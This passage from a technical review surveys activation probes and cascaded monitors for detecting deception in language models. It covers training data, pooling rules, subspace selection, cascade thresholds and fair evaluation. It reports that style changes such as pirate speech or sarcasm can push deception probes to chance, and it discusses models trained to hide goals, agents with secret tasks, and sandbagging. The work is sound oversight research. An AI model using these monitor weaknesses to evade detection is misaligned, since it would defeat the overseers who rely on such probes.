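New training examples have often helped without any change to the pooling rule. McKenzie and colleagues first trained their high-stakes probes on synthetic messages, then on a few labelled examples from the datasets they would be tested on. As few as 32 of these deployment examples clearly improved the average AUROC for both attention and the soft maximum. With more examples, the probes overtook the best language-model monitor in the study, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. That monitor had no extra training, so the comparison favours the probes. The synthetic messages were still useful with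 256 deployment examples.

Half of those 32 examples were high-stakes, but a developer who wants to detect deception may have thousands of honest responses and only a few confirmed lies. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the extra honest responses help. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with one to ten dishonest responses and either 340 honest responses or an equally small number. For the five best probes, using 340 honest responses raised the AUROC by 0.055 on average and detection at a 1% false-positive rate by 3.4 percentage points.

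The same approach was less reliable on new data. In a parallel test on spam, extra negative examples improved detection of spam emails by 9.3 points but reduced detection of spam text messages by 3.1 points. Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write more spam. Doubling the positive examples with generated spam helped about as much as doubling them with real spam, but using ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn the model's writing style.

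A change in writing style can reduce a deception probe to chance. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on four Gemma 3 models, and the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ordinary text. The researchers then changed the style in eight ways, including pirate speech, poetry and sarcasm. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 on the 27-billion-parameter one, according to a detailed summary of the paper. Adding examples in four of the styles to the training data raised the average on the other four to 0.979 and 0.983, respectively.

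These probes read only the final token both before and after the repair, so the final activation still carried the signal in unfamiliar styles. The first probe had learned a way of reading it that worked only for plain text. A different pooling rule might have been less fragile, but it was not needed. Even after the repair, probes trained on one kind of deception transferred poorly to others. The lies also came from instructions to deceive, so the probes may partly detect the instruction.

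Hollinsworth and colleagues ran the largest test of how the amount of training data affects detection of a model's own misconduct. They trained probes on between 3,000 and 153,000 transcripts from 28 sources and tested them on agents with a secret task. Detection was still improving at the largest size. Even with more data, the choice of tokens still mattered on at least one model, Kimi K3, where reading many tokens clearly helped.

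More flexible detectors also have trouble with new kinds of lies. A fine-tuned model can combine tokens in almost any way, so no fixed pooling rule limits it. Researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog collected lies from open models in 12 settings and fine-tuned the same models to answer whether they had lied. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds of lies, but the AUROC was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds.

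### Keeping the directions that transfer

Another way to make a probe transfer is to limit which parts of an activation it can use. Principal component analysis finds a set of perpendicular directions in the training activations, ordered by how much the activations vary along each one. If P is a matrix whose columns are a few of these directions, the probe's score becomes

s = w·(Pᵀx) + b,

so w has only a few weights to learn and cannot respond to anything outside the chosen directions.

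*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, presented at ICML 2026, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with three deception datasets that were not used for training. With the right small set of components, the probe did nearly as well as probes trained directly on the new datasets. Finding that set without labels from the new data is difficult. The researchers showed a language model the examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and asked whether the component seemed to represent deception in general. On reports of insider trading, keeping the components with the best ratings closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one using the best set of components. On sandbagging, it closed only 25%. If the ordinary probe scored 0.70 and the best one 0.90 on both datasets, the results would be about 0.86 and 0.75.

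The components that the ordinary probe relied on most seemed to encode surface features of its training data, which helps explain why changing the pooling rule cannot fix such a probe.

Subspace selection could change which token scores highest, for example by removing a component that responds to technical vocabulary. The maximum may benefit from this more than the mean, so it would be useful to compare pooling rules before and after selection.

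### How a second check changes the best pooling rule

A cascade is a monitor with two or more stages. A probe that uses little compute scores every case, and a language model that uses more compute evaluates only some of them. In the version by Kramár and colleagues, the probe has two thresholds. It clears cases that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model.

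To choose the thresholds, they sort the validation cases by probe score and start by sending all of them to the language model. Let L(j) be the error added if the probe clears the j lowest-scoring cases by itself, and R(k) the error added if it flags the k highest-scoring ones. The two groups don't overlap, so the total added error is

L(j) + R(k),

and the number of language-model calls saved is j + k. The algorithm repeatedly takes cases from whichever end adds less error per call saved, after smoothing both curves so that this greedy choice is optimal. The added error can be negative, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

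Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the lowest error, below that of either the probe or Flash alone. Another setting beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. However, the uncertainty is large, and Kramár and colleagues read these results directly from the test data.

McKenzie and colleagues instead send the cases closest to the median probe score to the second model and average the two scores. This worked better than either method alone for all but the strongest language model, even when the second model was worse than the probe. In one combination, sending 40% of cases to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B worked as well as sending it all of them. But half of their test cases were high-stakes, so the median lay near the boundary between the classes. If one response in a thousand is deceptive, the median response is honest, and a monitor would do better to send the highest-scoring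 cases.

More false alarms are acceptable from a pooling rule when a second model checks the responses it flags. Suppose there are 100,000 honest responses and 100 lies. Rule A flags 1% of the honest responses and 50% of the lies, and rule B flags 10% and 90%. The second model confirms 90% of the lies it checks and wrongly confirms 1% of the honest responses, independently of the probe.

| | Responses sent to second check | Lies caught at the end | False alarms at the end |
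|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 1,050 | 45 | 10 |
| Rule B | 10,090 | 81 | 100 |

Rule B would be unusable alone because it raises 10,000 false alarms, but in the cascade it catches almost twice as many lies if the developer can run ten times as many checks. A lie that the first stage clears is never caught, whereas a false alarm at that stage mainly uses extra compute. This favours rules that react to brief peaks, such as a maximum per head, as long as they don't flag most of the traffic.

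In the Gemini results, changing how heavily each type of error is weighted can change the ranking. Among the probes trained only on short prompts, attention windows with a maximum per head had the lowest weighted error under the original weights, but came fourth when misses counted a fifth as much. Plain attention rose from sixth to third. A developer should therefore compare rules at the number of second checks it can run, with a new threshold for each rule.

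### What a fair comparison of pooling rules requires

A comparison of pooling rules should use the same training examples, scored span and choice of layers for every rule. The effect of the span should be tested separately, because scoring the last token and scoring the whole response can give opposite results on the same dataset. Formatting markers and earlier reasoning should be included in the span for every rule or for none. Each rule also needs its own tuning on validation data, since settings that suit a large attention probe can badly undertrain a linear one. Results should be reported separately for each dataset so that opposite effects don't cancel out.

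The honest and deceptive responses should have similar lengths. Otherwise a probe that knows nothing about honesty can appear to work. Suppose token scores are pure noise, deceptive responses have 1,000 tokens and honest ones have 100. The highest of the 1,100 scores in a pair of responses is equally likely to fall on any token, so it falls in the deceptive response with probability

1,000/1,100 ≈ 0.91.

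Max pooling would therefore reach an AUROC of 0.91 without detecting anything, whereas mean pooling would stay at 0.5. If the honest responses were longer, max pooling would score 0.09. This matters especially for tests on models trained to misbehave. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* warns that their outputs may differ in length, style or language, and that these differences are hard to separate from signs of deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues controlled for length and the number of messages in their training data. Reporting the AUROC of length alone would reveal any remaining difference in length.

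One training run per pooling rule is too few to compare rules. If the AUROC varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between two five-seed averages has a standard error of about 0.006, so a lead of 0.01 could easily be due to chance. Studies should report the spread over seeds and, if they select a single probe, use validation data to select it. They should also report a confidence interval for the uncertainty from a small test set, which more seeds do not reduce.

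Comparisons should also report detection rates at low false-positive rates, because detection can differ greatly even when AUROC differs little. When *AgentDecept* widened its target from falsified information to include concealment and evasive answers, AUROC fell by only 0.036, to 0.943, but detection at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns fell by 21 percentage points, to 35.9%. Measuring detection at such low false-positive rates requires many honest examples. A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate depends on a single response if there are 100 honest ones, and on only about ten if there are 1,000. The threshold should also be set on data separate from the test set. Hollinsworth and colleagues set theirs on the same honest steps that they used for testing, which guarantees the intended false-positive rate on those steps but not in deployment.

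Finally, a comparison needs baselines that don't use a probe. A classifier given only the text can test whether wording alone predicts the labels, and a language model used as a monitor can show how well a developer could do without activations. Parrack and colleagues also measure how much a probe adds to such a monitor. When the probe is applied to a follow-up question, the model's own answer is another baseline. On eight models trained to hide a goal, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after the question "Did you respond truthfully?". This measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their largest probe. A pooling rule that beat another by 0.02 on these models might still add little to the model's own answer.
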